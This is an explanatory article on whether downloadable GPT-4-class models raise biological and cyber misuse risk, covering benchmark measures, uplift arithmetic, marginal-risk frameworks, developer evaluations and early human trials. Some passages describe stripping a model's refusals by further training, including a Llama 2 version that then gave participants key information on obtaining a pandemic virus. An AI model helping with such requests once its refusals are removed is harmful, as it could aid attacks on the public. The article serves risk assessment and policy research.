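# Whether GPT-4-class open-weights models are dangerous, and what benchmark scores can show about it

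## GPT-4-class models that anyone can download

An open-weights model is an artificial intelligence model whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. The companies that trained most of the best-known language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, instead keep them on their own servers and sell access. Since 2023 researchers, companies and governments have argued about whether it is safe to release the parameters. Much of the argument concerns models about as capable as GPT-4, which the American company OpenAI released in March 2023. The main fear is that if anyone could download such a model, it would help someone carry out a biological or cyber attack. People often cite benchmark scores as evidence. A benchmark score is the share of a fixed set of test questions that a model answers correctly, and most of the commonly used questions have nothing to do with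 weapons or hacking.

### What a developer gives up

A language model is a large mathematical function. It takes a stretch of text, computes a probability for each word fragment that could come next, picks one, and repeats. The probabilities depend on the model's weights, or parameters, which are billions of numbers that training adjusts a little at a time to improve the predictions. The program that does the arithmetic is short and mostly public. The weights are the expensive part, and they are stored as a file. Llama 3.1 405B, which the American company Meta released in July 2024, has 405 billion weights, which take up about 810 gigabytes at two bytes each. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, from August 2025, needs about 16 gigabytes of memory, the amount on a good gaming graphics card.

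Anyone who has downloaded a model's weights needs nothing more from the developer. For CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), staff at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body, downloaded the weights of GLM-5.2, a new Chinese model, from Hugging Face, a public site for sharing models. They ran it on their own cloud servers rather than through Z.ai's service. They also stored each weight in 8 bits instead of 16, which halves the memory the weights take up, and checked that the model still reproduced the developer's published scores on two tests. A downloader can also change how the model behaves by training it further on any examples they choose.

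Open-weights models are usually not fully open source, because developers withhold the training data and much of the training code. Developers also attach licences. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the abilities and costs of AI models, classifies releases as unrestricted, restricted or non-commercial. These terms matter to companies but do little to stop someone who is already planning a crime.

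A company that serves a model from its own machines can screen what users type, close accounts, run separate filter programs around the model, fix a fault for everyone overnight, or withdraw the model. These controls work only because every request passes through the company's computers. Once the weights are released, people can run the model elsewhere, and the company does not see their requests. It can publish a corrected version, but people who prefer the old one will keep it. The released model is still trained to refuse harmful requests, but CAISI notes that users who host it themselves can get around this.

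In practice the loss of control is often partial, because many people use open models through a hosting company. OpenRouter is a marketplace that gives software developers access to hundreds of models. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) reports that the five most used there in July 2026 were all Chinese open-weights models. A hosting company can monitor and ban users, as OpenAI can, but it may choose not to. Users who object to this can run the model at home or on a rented server.

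### Why GPT-4 became the yardstick

GPT-4 was far ahead of its rivals when it came out, and it held the top place on Epoch AI's combined index of test results for roughly a year. The next-longest lead, by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months. Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4 in February 2024. The top model then changed 17 times, according to The Decoder, and the median stay at the top was about seven weeks.

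For a year no model was better than GPT-4, so people who wanted to set a threshold for AI capability set it at GPT-4's level. In the best-known case, the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning organisation, published an open letter in March 2023 calling on laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4.

In the summer of 2023, open models were well short of GPT-4. Llama 2 70B, the strongest of them, has a score of 113 on Epoch's index, against about 126 for GPT-4. That gap is wider than the one between the best open and closed models in 2026. The debate about open models at GPT-4's level was therefore at first about models that were expected but did not yet exist. Researchers could test GPT-4 through OpenAI's service and ask what would follow if an equally able model could be downloaded, so much of the early evidence is about GPT-4.

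### Three measures of "GPT-4-class"

"GPT-4-class" means "about as capable as the original GPT-4". There are at least three ways to define that precisely, and they give different answers about which models qualify.

One way to judge whether a model is GPT-4-class is to compare scores on a single benchmark. The usual choice for GPT-4 was MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding), which Dan Hendrycks and colleagues published in 2020. It has nearly 16,000 four-option questions in 57 subjects, from school mathematics to law and medicine. A typical question describes a patient and offers four diagnoses, or describes a legal dispute and offers four rulings. Much of the test is recall, but it also requires some reasoning. Guessing scores 25% on average. Untrained crowd workers scored 34.5%, and Hendrycks and colleagues estimated that experts would score about 90% in their own fields. OpenAI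 reported 86.4% for GPT-4, up from 70% for GPT-3.5.

GPQA is a harder benchmark, which David Rein and colleagues at New York University released in 2023. It has 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, written by people who had doctorates or were working on one. They were meant to be hard to answer by searching the web. To answer a chemistry question, for example, someone might have to work through a series of reactions correctly to find the structure of the final product. Experts in the relevant field scored 65%, or 74% not counting mistakes they later recognised. GPT-4 scored 39%, and capable people from other fields scored 34% with free use of the web and an average of more than half an hour per question.

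GPT-4 came close to the estimate for experts on MMLU, but on GPQA it did only slightly better than an educated non-expert with a search engine. Later developers mostly report scores on a subset, GPQA Diamond, which CAISI describes as the questions that both expert checkers answered correctly and most non-experts got wrong. GPT-4's score on Diamond is about the same as on the full set, but the expert score of 65% is for the full set and doesn't apply to Diamond.

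Another way is to count the floating-point operations (FLOP) used in training. Epoch AI estimates 2.1 × 10^25 for GPT-4, though OpenAI has never published a number. The EU's AI Act sets a threshold of the same order, presuming that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP carries "systemic risk" and placing extra duties on its developer. Regulators like compute because a developer can know it before the model exists, and because nobody can change it by practising on test questions. But compute only measures the effort put into training, so regulators have to assume that more effort produces a more able model.

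The remaining measure is the index on which GPT-4 led for so long, the Epoch Capabilities Index, or ECI. It combines results from many benchmarks into one number. Epoch AI fits an S-shaped curve to each benchmark, which in its simplest form is

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

where C is the capability of the model, D is the difficulty of the benchmark and a is how sharply scores climb around that difficulty. When C equals D the expected score is one half. Far above D the curve flattens near 100%, and the benchmark stops telling strong models apart, a state called saturation. Epoch does not set the difficulties by hand. It estimates them together with the capabilities, from the overlaps between models that took the same tests, so that a model from 2023 and one from 2026 can sit on one scale even if they share few benchmarks. A model needs at least four results to get a score.

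The scale's units are arbitrary. Epoch set Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from June 2024, at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5, from August 2025, at 150. GPT-4 scores 125.8 or 125.96, depending on the edition, because each new fit shifts old scores slightly. Epoch's uncertainty interval for GPT-4 is wider than that difference, running from 121.5 to 134.0.

The compute and index figures in the table come from Epoch AI. The developers reported the benchmark scores themselves, except for GPT-4's score on GPQA. Prompts and question sets vary, so a difference of a point or two means little.

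| Model | Released | Training compute (FLOP) | ECI | MMLU | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10^25 | 126.0 | 86.4% | 39% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | 3.8 × 10^25 | 129.1 | 87.3% | 51.1% |
| Phi-4 | December 2024 | 9.3 × 10^23 | 131.2 | 84.8% | 56.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 3.3 × 10^24 | 133.1 | 88.5% | 59.1% |
| gpt-oss-20b | August 2025 | 5.5 × 10^23 | none | 85.3% | 71.5% |
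| gpt-oss-120b | August 2025 | 4.9 × 10^24 | 140.8 | 90.0% | 80.1% |

Llama 3.1 405B is the only one of these open models that is GPT-4-class by compute, but every model with a score on the index ranks above GPT-4. Phi-4, a small Microsoft model, and gpt-oss-20b score slightly below GPT-4 on MMLU and far above it on GPQA, so a person could cite published scores to call either model weaker or much stronger than GPT-4.

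Training compute has become the least reliable way to identify a GPT-4-class model. Phi-4 used about 1/23 of GPT-4's training compute but scores five points higher on the index. This is partly because Microsoft trained it largely on text written by stronger models, and Phi-4's total excludes the compute that went into those models. The gpt-oss models also write out long reasoning before they answer, which shifts some of the compute from training to use. The EU AI Act's compute threshold has the same problem. Epoch estimates that DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a Chinese open-weights model released in April 2026, took 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP to train, slightly below the threshold, although the Act allows the European Commission to designate models below it on other grounds.

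Size would be an even worse guide. The commentator scaling01 (2026) puts GPT-4 at 1.8 trillion parameters in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, but OpenAI has not confirmed this. If that figure is right, no open model was as large as GPT-4 until July 2026.

The index is the best of the three for dating events because no single test's quirks determine the score. But models with the same score can have different abilities. Microsoft reports that Phi-4 scored 3% on SimpleQA, a test of memory for obscure facts, while OpenAI's GPT-4o, a successor to GPT-4, scored 39%. In the same report, Phi-4 beat GPT-4o on GPQA. Small models seem to learn reasoning more easily than facts. Epoch AI also warns that a highly specialised model can get a low index score and still be very capable in its field.

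### How open models got there

Even with the index, the date when open models matched GPT-4 depends on which version of GPT-4 is used for comparison. OpenAI replaced the March 2023 version in June of that year, and the June version scores about four points lower, at 121.8. Meta's Llama 3 70B exceeded that score in April 2024, with 122.7. In June 2024 the Chinese company Alibaba released Qwen2-72B, which scores a quarter of a point below the March version. Llama 3.1 405B was the first open model in Epoch's table to score above the March version, on 23 July 2024, sixteen months after GPT-4 appeared. The French company Mistral AI followed a day later with Mistral Large 2, which scores 127.6 and has a non-commercial licence. The uncertainty intervals of all these models overlap with GPT-4's, so the match can't be dated much more precisely than between April and July 2024.

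Anyone could download Llama 3.1 405B, but few people had the hardware to run it at home. Even in compressed form, it needed a server with eight data-centre graphics cards. Universities and firms could own such a server, and individuals could rent one by the hour.

The compute needed to train such models then fell quickly. DeepSeek, a Chinese laboratory, released DeepSeek-V3 in December 2024, and it scored four points above Llama 3.1 405B with less than a tenth of the training compute. A month later, DeepSeek released DeepSeek-R1, a version that reasons at length before answering. It scored 139.9, almost fourteen points above GPT-4, a larger gap than the one between GPT-4 and Llama 2.

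The models also got smaller. Phi-4, with 14 billion parameters, fits on a single consumer graphics card once compressed. So does Google's Gemma 3 27B, released in March 2025, which scores 131.1 on Epoch's index. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b followed that August. It has too few results in Epoch's data for an index score, but OpenAI reports 71.5% on GPQA Diamond, nearly double GPT-4's score. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an estimate from the same month that models small enough for consumer cards match the best performance of the day within a year. Matching GPT-4 took longer. Phi-4, the first model of that size to pass it in Epoch's table, came out 21 months after GPT-4.

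These scores may be somewhat inflated. Epoch AI points out that, compared with closed models, open-weights models tend to do worse on private benchmarks than on public ones, plausibly because their developers tune harder for the public tests. Such tuning might account for much of a lead of three or five points over GPT-4, but it is hard to believe that it accounts for a lead of fourteen.

### Where open models stand now

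By 2026 the leading open-weights models were well ahead of GPT-4. Kimi K2.6, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released with unrestricted weights in April 2026, scores 151.6 on Epoch AI's index, above GPT-5 and more than 25 points above GPT-4. When Epoch launched the index, it noted that five points roughly corresponded to a doubling of the length of task a model can complete, as measured by the evaluation organisation METR. Taken at face value, that makes five doublings since GPT-4. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, scored 91.4% on GPQA Diamond in CAISI's testing, and CAISI judged it about level overall with OpenAI's GPT-5.2 of December 2025. Moonshot's larger Kimi K3 followed in July. By scaling01's count, it beat OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 of the 35 tests that Moonshot chose to publish, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on 12.

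In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the best open models lagged behind closed models by an average of three months, or about seven index points. In May 2026, it found a lag of four months, or eight points, for the period since January.

Epoch's May figure is based on a lenient test of whether an open model has caught up with a closed one. For each day, Epoch takes the best open model available and finds the latest date on which the leading closed model was "not significantly better". To decide that, it reshuffles the benchmark data many times, refits the index each time, and counts the open model as having caught up if it comes out ahead in at least 5% of the refits. When Epoch required the open model's central estimate to be strictly higher, the lag grew from four months to six.

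A rough check favors the stricter figure. According to Epoch AI, the frontier of the index has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, and at that pace an eight-point gap amounts to about seven months. The lenient test may also explain how the average lag since January 2023 can be three months when open models took sixteen months to pass GPT-4. GPT-4's interval is so wide that a clearly weaker model could count as level with it.

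The lag varies with the test. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) used a different composite, the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, and found that GLM-5.2 matched a closed model from 3.4 months earlier, though it scored 51 and the best closed model at the time scored 60. The lag looks longer in narrower fields. Epoch AI puts it at about seven months on a test of spatial reasoning about furniture assembly, and six to seven months for cyber skills.

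The general figure is probably too small, both because of the tuning for public tests and because closed laboratories do not always release their strongest models, and Epoch can only score models with enough public results. Distances on the index also change over time. In October 2025 Epoch described seven points as about the distance from OpenAI's o3 to GPT-5, but in its May 2026 table the two are less than three points apart. For the first half of 2026, the lag on the index seems to be between four and seven months, with the upper end more likely. The lag is probably longer on private tests, which developers cannot tune for so easily.

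GPT-4-class models have been available for download since the middle of 2024, so it is too late to decide whether they should be. They now run on a home computer, and much stronger models are available on the same websites. A government that concluded tomorrow that GPT-4-class models were dangerous could not recall them. Nobody knows how many copies of Llama 3.1 405B or Phi-4 exist. Those copies will also keep working as the tools around them improve, so a judgement about a model that was right in 2024 may need revisiting even if the weights haven't changed.

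GPT-4's level is also useful for testing whether general benchmark scores show how dangerous a model is. Each time a stronger open model appears, people infer its danger from those scores, and a lag of a few months leaves them little time for anything more careful. That inference is hard to check for the newest models but easier at GPT-4's level, because researchers have had years to run experiments with real people and to see what the released models were used for.

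## Uplift, and the baseline it is measured against

Researchers who study dangerous capabilities try to measure uplift, which is how much a model changes a person's chance of completing a task. The baseline is whatever the person would use without the model, such as a library, a search engine or another language model. Much of the disagreement about open models comes from people using different baselines, often without saying so.

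### Differences, ratios and odds

Suppose someone would complete a task with probability p0 using the baseline and p1 using the model. The uplift can then be a difference or a ratio:

difference = p1 − p0

ratio = p1 / p0

Rises from 1% to 3% and from 30% to 90% are both threefold, but the first is a gain of 2 percentage points and the second is a gain of 60.

Trials often report an odds ratio, which is easy to misread. The odds of success are p / (1 − p), where p is the probability of success. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, cites a study in which non-experts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a workable laboratory protocol, compared with people who had only the internet. If 20% of people would succeed with only the internet, that odds ratio means 54% would succeed with the model, which is 2.7 times the probability.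 If 50% would succeed with only the internet, the figure with the model is 82%, or about 1.6 times the probability.

A measured difference can also be due to luck, or too small to matter. Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, therefore call uplift "material" only when the effect is statistically significant and of meaningful size. Their baseline is public tools alone, such as a search engine. They also distinguish help with writing a new plan from help with improving an existing one. To measure the second kind, they had people write a plan without the model one day and revise it with the model the next. No group revised without the model, so some of the improvement may come from the extra day's work.

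### Knowledge, refusals and harm

Uplift depends on the user as well as the model, but most tests of dangerous capability measure the model's knowledge. A model may contain a lot of relevant knowledge and still be little help, because the user already knows it, can find it quickly elsewhere, or can't tell the model's good answers from its bad ones.

Uplift also depends on whether the model is willing to answer. In Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), Beam, the company's first open-weights model, refused about 65% of a set of high-risk biology requests. Refusals reduce uplift for someone who gives up when the model refuses, but they do much less against someone prepared to retrain it, so evaluators sometimes report scores with refusals left out. On one set of advanced biology questions, Beam scored 37.9% when refusals counted as wrong answers and 39.8% when they were excluded.

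Uplift is also distinct from harm. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, treats a model's capability as a hazard, the release of a weapon as an event, and the deaths as a consequence. For the hazard to become an event, somebody has to want to release the weapon, try, succeed and avoid being caught. A model that tripled an attack's chance of success would cause no deaths if nobody attempted the attack.

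### Novices, experts and the developers' thresholds

The same model helps different people by different amounts. A state weapons programme already has trained staff, laboratories and materials. A novice has none of these, and may learn a lot about weapons from a model but still be far from able to build one.

"Novice" has no standard meaning. For biology, Gupta and colleagues recruited people who had taken at least one college course in microbiology or a related subject but had no life sciences degree. Reflection AI's trial recruited people who had studied outside science, technology, engineering and mathematics, and only up to undergraduate level. Someone who has taken a microbiology course knows which questions to ask, so the two studies could get different results from the same model.

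Developers build such distinctions into the thresholds that govern their releases. In the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI rates a model "High" in biology and chemistry if it gives novices meaningful help that enables them to create a known biological or chemical threat. The framework defines a novice as anyone with a basic technical background in the field, and the baseline is the tools available in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. In cybersecurity, a model is rated High if it removes bottlenecks to scaling up attacks, for example by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets.

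Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) summarises the company's thresholds, which describe outcomes. CB1 concerns the spread of medium-impact chemical and biological weapons to people of low or moderate skill, and CB2 concerns the spread of high-impact biological weapons to highly skilled people. The two cyber outcomes are a model breaking into a well-protected corporate network from start to finish without human help, and a model finding and reliably exploiting critical unknown flaws in popular software before defenders can patch them.

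OpenAI's High is closer to CB1 than to CB2, because High and CB1 both concern people who lack expertise. None of these definitions includes a probability, so each company has to decide how much help is "meaningful", and two companies with the same results could decide differently.

### A project with five steps

An invented example shows how much depends on the choice of measure. A novice attempts a project with five steps. Four depend on information, such as choosing a method or working out why something failed, and with a search engine the novice has a 50% chance of getting each of them right. The other step is difficult physical work, at which the novice has a 2% chance. If the steps succeed or fail independently, the overall chance is

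0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.02 = 0.00125

or 0.125%, one in 800. Now the novice gets a model that raises each of the four information steps to 90%:

0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.02 ≈ 0.0131

The chance is now 1.3%, or about one in 76. That is 10.5 times the baseline and 1.2 percentage points above it, so a person could truthfully say that the model makes success about ten times as likely, or that a novice using it would still fail about 99% of the time.

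The small number applies to one attempt. If a hundred such novices try independently, the chance that at least one succeeds goes from 12% to 73%. A risk estimate therefore needs a figure for how many people would try, and nobody has a good one.

The novice's chance of completing the physical step doesn't affect the ratio, but it greatly affects the difference. If that chance is 50%, the model raises the overall chance of success from 3.1% to 32.8%. The ratio is still 10.5, but the gain is now 30 percentage points.

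A trained person might have the same 50% chance at the physical work but get each information step right 90% of the time without help. If a model raises that 90% to 95%, the person's overall chance of success rises from 32.8% to 40.7%. The new chance is only 1.24 times the old one, but the gain of about eight percentage points is nearly seven times the original novice's. Trials that recruit only novices could therefore miss the people whose chances a model raises by the most percentage points, though there are far fewer of these people and they were already the most dangerous.

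Now suppose a different open model, already on the internet, gives the novice the same 90% on each information step. A new model of equal ability adds nothing, because the novice's chance is 1.3% with or without it. The new model still gives a tenfold uplift over a search engine. Two people can easily argue about the new model's uplift without noticing that one is comparing it with a search engine and the other with the old model.

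### What the independence assumption hides

Multiplying the five chances assumes that the steps are independent. But people differ in ability, so someone who gets one step right is more likely to get the next one right. In an extreme case, half of all novices can do all four information steps and the other half can do none. Each of those steps still has a 50% success rate, but the overall chance is 0.5 × 0.02, or 1%, which is eight times the figure under independence. If the model raises the share who can do all four to 90%, the overall chance becomes 1.8%. The ratio is then 1.8 instead of 10.5, even though the success rates for the individual steps are the same as in the independent case. Evaluators who test steps separately and multiply the results could therefore badly overstate the ratio.

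The calculation also allows only one try per step. With three tries at each information step, the novice's chance of getting a given step right without the model is 87.5%, and the overall chance is 1.2%. The model raises the overall chance only to 2.0%. But people can only try again if they realise that something has gone wrong, and a model might help most with noticing errors.

Treating the steps as independent also assumes that the model doesn't change the chance of completing the physical step. If the model's troubleshooting advice raised that chance from 2% to 4%, the overall chance with the model would double to 2.6%. Whether models help with physical work is an empirical question, and CSIS cites a laboratory trial with 153 participants that found no significant effect of mid-2025 models on completing a multistage task.

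The example still shows how the baseline and the choice of measure change the answer, though the number 10.5 is not an estimate of anything.

### Marginal risk

A model's uplift over a search engine matters for judging how dangerous the world has become. A developer deciding whether to release a model usually wants to know the marginal risk, which is how much danger that one release would add.

The most influential account of marginal risk is *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* by Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), which defines it as the extent to which open models increase the risk of intentional misuse beyond closed models or existing technologies such as web search. The paper also proposes a six-step framework for assessing marginal risk, and *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) lists the steps. The framework would apply to the invented project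 as follows.

1. Specify the threat model. "Bioterrorism" would be too vague, whereas a novice with a search engine attempting these five steps is something an analyst can study.
2. Analyse the existing risk without open models. Here that is 0.125% per attempt, multiplied by the number of people who try.
3. Analyse the existing defences. Some companies that make DNA to order screen what customers ask for, and defences like this are part of the reason why a physical step can be so hard.
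4. Present evidence of the marginal risk. The best evidence would be a trial comparing people who have the new model with people who have the best alternative.
5. Analyse how difficult it would be to defend against the added risk. A flaw in software may need only a patch, while a new disease may need a vaccine.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions. The independence of the steps would be one.

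Kapoor and colleagues surveyed research on seven kinds of misuse, including biological weapons, cyberattacks, disinformation and scams. They found that most past studies did not clearly assess marginal risk, and that researchers had reached conflicting conclusions partly because they worked on different parts of the problem with different assumptions. They judged the marginal risk to be low in some cases, such as the use of models to find software vulnerabilities automatically.

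That was in February 2024, before any open model had matched GPT-4, so the judgement about software vulnerabilities in particular needs checking against newer models. For biological weapons and several other kinds of misuse, the main finding was that the evidence was insufficient. This supports doing better studies, but people sometimes wrongly cite it as a finding that the risk is low.

The definition also contains two baselines, closed models and older technology, and an analyst can reach opposite conclusions depending on which one is used. An open model equal to GPT-4 adds a lot to what people can do with a search engine. It seems to add nothing to what they could already do with GPT-4 through OpenAI's service. But OpenAI controls that service, so an attacker gets less from GPT-4 than its test scores would suggest. Kapoor and colleagues list the loss of this control as a distinctive property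 of open models. An open model could therefore add risk without being more capable than the closed one.

### The government's version

The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration also took a marginal approach in its 2024 report on open models, considering benefits as well as risks. In July 2024, the US AI Safety Institute, then part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), published a first draft of guidelines on misuse. TechFreedom (2024), a think tank, objected that the draft did not apply the same marginal analysis to open models.

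The second draft of the U.S. AI Safety Institute's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025) covers only the additional or new risk that a model introduces. It asks developers to begin by listing threat profiles. Each profile names an actor, the chain of tasks needed to cause harm, the tasks a model could help with, and the harm itself. Developers should then estimate how likely and how severe the harm in each profile would be, given the tools already available to the actor, including existing models. They should also consider how many malicious actors there may be, what physical resources those actors would need, and whether the model would make attacks cheaper or more frequent.

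This is much the same reasoning as in the five-step example. The institute points out that harm often requires a chain of tasks and that a model may help with only some of them. It also warns that a cheap test may suggest a dangerous capability that more realistic tests fail to confirm. It suggests using cheap tests mainly to show that a model lacks a capability, and moving to more expensive ones if the results are unclear or worrying.

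The guidelines are voluntary, and the draft seems never to have been finalized. The consultation closed on 15 March 2025, and Digital Policy Alert's *National Institute of Standards and Technology updated guidelines on managing misuse risk* lists the comments as still being processed. Developers have adopted the general approach anyway.

### How Meta and Reflection AI applied it

Meta's Code World Model is a 32-billion-parameter open-weights model for programming. To decide whether it was safe to release, Meta compared it with three models that people could already download: Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and Meta's own Llama 4 Maverick.

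On a set of 40 hacking puzzles, Code World Model solved 10, while the three older models solved between 7 and 11. None of the four fully broke into any of ten practice machines. Code World Model solved one of Meta's 12 private software-exploitation tasks, and the others solved one or two. On a multiple-choice test of hazardous biological knowledge, it scored 78.1%, while the others scored between 83.2% and 86.4%. In each group of cyber and biology tests for which Meta published scores, at least one of the older models did better. Meta concluded that the release was unlikely to add meaningfully to existing risk, and rated the model's risk "moderate", which is within its framework's limits for release.

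Reflection AI tested Beam, which has 501 billion parameters, against 12 open models, including Kimi K3, GLM-5.2, DeepSeek V4 Pro and gpt-oss-120b. The company rates a risk as "Limited" if the model neither materially shifts the balance between attack and defence nor materially expands the threats relative to comparable open-weights models. It gave Beam that rating for biological weapons, chemical weapons, cyber offence and loss of control.

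Both companies used three biology tests on practical laboratory problems. The table gives the scores and the reference figure for human experts.

| Test | Human experts | Code World Model | Best of Meta's three | Beam | Best of Reflection AI's twelve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Molecular biology (MBCT) | 33% | 32.7% | 47.4% | 48.5% | 59.3% |
| Human pathogens (HPCT) | 31% | 31.2% | 48.1% | 61.0% | 60.7% |
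| Virology, text only (VCT) | 21–22% | 23.8% | 40.7% | 52.0% | 56.4% |

The two companies used different versions of the virology test, and possibly of the pathogen test, so small differences between the reports mean little.

Beam ranked in the middle on molecular biology, joint third on virology and first on human pathogens. Its results on chemistry and hacking were also within the range of the other models. It scored 62.4% on a multiple-choice test of hazardous chemistry, on which the 13 models scored between 58.6% and 78.2%. The two strongest models each solved 31 of 50 hacking challenges. Beam solved 9 of the 14 easy challenges and about half of the 21 medium ones, but did not solve the only expert one. Reflection AI says that Beam did better than every other Western open model but worse than the leading models.

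It also ran a small trial in which ten novices planned a biological task with Beam and ten with Kimi K3. No group worked without a model, so the trial could compare the two models but could not measure either one's uplift over a search engine.

These comparisons have an advantage over measuring risk directly. If a test is too easy, or the evaluator gives the models poor tools, all the models' scores are likely to be wrong in the same direction, and the ranking may still be right. Meta's comparison models were all from 2025, although its report is dated May 2026. This makes the comparison more cautious, because people could download stronger models by the report's date.

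The new model may have more room to improve than the old ones, which is the weak point of the comparison. Meta did no malicious fine-tuning (further training to make a model comply with harmful requests or do harmful tasks better) because a malicious user, it reasoned, probably isn't an expert in developing language models. But a single expert could do the fine-tuning and share the model with everyone else.

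The table also shows how much the verdict depends on the baseline. Code World Model did about as well as human experts on all three tests, and Beam did much better than the experts. Both models would have failed under a rule against releasing any model that matches experts at solving laboratory problems. They passed because other models that anyone could download scored as high or higher. Beam had the highest score of all 13 models on the pathogen test, but Reflection AI still judged its contribution immaterial. That was reasonable, since the lead was only 0.3 points on a test with 100 questions, but the company does not say how big a lead it would have considered material.

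### When every release is only slightly better

Suppose that in the five-step project, each new model raises the chance of success on every information step by five percentage points, from 50% to 55%, then 60%, and so on up to 90%. That takes eight releases, each of which raises the overall chance of success by between 0.06 and 0.27 percentage points. All eight would pass a rule that allowed any release adding less than 0.3 points, and they would also pass a rule that no release may raise the existing chance by more than half, even though together they raise it tenfold.

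The arithmetic is correct, and the eight increases add up exactly to the total of 1.2 points. The problem is that each developer compares its own increase with zero, finds it small and releases its model, which then becomes part of the next developer's baseline. Meta's comparison set even included one of its own earlier models.

The problem is worse when companies release at the same time. If two companies each have a model that would raise the chance from 0.125% to 1.3%, and each expects the other to publish, both can correctly say that their own release will make no difference. A company that publishes first still brings the danger forward, and the months of extra access are part of its marginal risk, though evaluators rarely count them.

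The two developers' reports can't show that real risk has risen in this way, because test scores don't measure the chance of carrying out an attack. They do show that the baseline has moved. On the molecular biology test, for which both companies used 200 questions and the same expert reference, the best score in the comparison group rose from 47.4% in Meta's report to 59.3% in Reflection AI's. A model that scored 55% would have beaten the first group but not the second.

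Reflection AI's strictest rating, "Critical", is also relative. A model would get this rating for cyber offence if it made a decisive contribution to a severe attack that would not have been possible with an already released open model, or with a frontier model lacking robust safeguards. Taken literally, this means that once a model of either kind is available, no later model of equal ability can be Critical, however much damage people could do with it.

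One reply is for developers to set an absolute threshold in advance for how much help is too much, and to withhold any model above it, whatever else is available. Meta's CB1 and CB2 describe outcomes that could serve this purpose, although in the Code World Model report Meta argued from the comparison with other models. Setting such a threshold and measuring models against it is much harder than ranking them. It can also require developers to withhold a model when an equally dangerous one is already on thousands of computers. Doing so protects hardly anybody, and legitimate users lose a model that may refuse more harmful requests than the ones they have.

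Another reply is to freeze the baseline. OpenAI does this by using 2021 tools as its baseline, and so do evaluations that compare a model with a search engine alone. A developer using a frozen baseline would see the whole tenfold increase in the example, however many steps it came in, but could not tell how much its own release had caused. A frozen baseline also becomes harder to reproduce over time, because search engines now include answers written by language models.

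Defenders of the marginal approach can answer that developers control only their own releases, so it makes sense to judge them by what those releases add. On this view, total risk is a problem for governments, which can fund vaccines, require DNA companies to screen orders or set rules for every developer at once. Defences may also improve as models do, and Kapoor and colleagues expect marginal risk to change with both. This is a good answer if somebody is tracking total risk. Otherwise, the least careful developer sets the standard for everyone, because its release raises the baseline for the others.

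Reporting both numbers is probably sensible. The marginal figure should guide decisions about whether to withhold a particular model, while the figure against a frozen baseline should guide how worried to be and how much to spend on defence. A developer could also add up the increases since a fixed date and investigate further when the total passed a limit, even if its own contribution was small.

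For GPT-4-class models, the two figures now differ. Releasing another such model in late 2026 would add almost nothing, unless it had some unusual speciality, because people can already download much stronger ones. How much a GPT-4-class model helps someone who would otherwise have only a search engine is a separate question, and answering it requires trials in which some participants have no model.

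## What trials with people have found

The earliest studies of whether language models help people make biological weapons did not include a comparison group without one. In *Can large language models democratize access to dual-use biotechnology?*, Soice, Rocha and colleagues (2023) describe a class exercise at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). Non-scientist students spent an hour testing whether chatbots would help a non-expert cause a pandemic. The chatbots named four possible pathogens, outlined how to make them, pointed to protocols and suppliers, and suggested that anyone without laboratory skills hire someone with them. Soice and colleagues concluded that language models would make pandemic agents widely accessible as soon as anyone credibly identified them, "even to people with little or no laboratory training".

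Later in 2023, Anjali Gopal and colleagues ran a similar exercise with an open-weights model. Participants asked two versions of Llama 2 70B how to obtain a historical pandemic virus, and did not hide their intentions. One version was Meta's release, and the other had been trained further and no longer refused such requests. Meta's version usually refused, while the altered version gave some participants nearly all of the key information.

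Gopal's exercise was good evidence that a model's refusals may not last once its weights are released. Both exercises were weak evidence of uplift. Nobody measured how much the same people would have found in the same time with a search engine, although much of the information was already in the scientific literature. Nobody did any laboratory work either, so the conclusion about people without laboratory training depended on the assumption that information was what they lacked.

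### Planning trials with models of GPT-4's generation

In January 2024 the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, published *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, a trial with a control group by Mouton, Lucas and Guest. Twelve teams of three researchers played malicious groups planning a biological attack. In each of four scenarios, one team had only the internet, a second had the internet and a model that RAND calls LLM A, and a third had the internet and LLM B. RAND did not identify the models, which were available in the summer of 2023. Each team had seven weeks, and each member could work up to 80 hours. Most teams combined someone who knew strategy, someone with experience in biology and someone used to language models.

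Eight experts scored each plan from 1 to 9 for biological feasibility and for operational feasibility. Mouton and colleagues multiplied the two scores and took the square root, so a plan with one good score and one very poor score would rate low overall. The internet-only teams averaged 3.52 and the teams with a model averaged 3.30, and none of the plans was good enough to carry out.

The difference of 0.22 points had a p-value of 0.64, meaning that a difference at least this large would occur by chance 64% of the time if the models had no effect. Researchers usually call a result statistically significant when its p-value is below 0.05. The trial therefore gave no reason to think that the models helped, but only limited reason to think that they didn't, because it had only 12 teams. The published figures imply a standard error of about 0.45 points, and with so few teams a difference had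 to reach about 1.0 points to count as significant.

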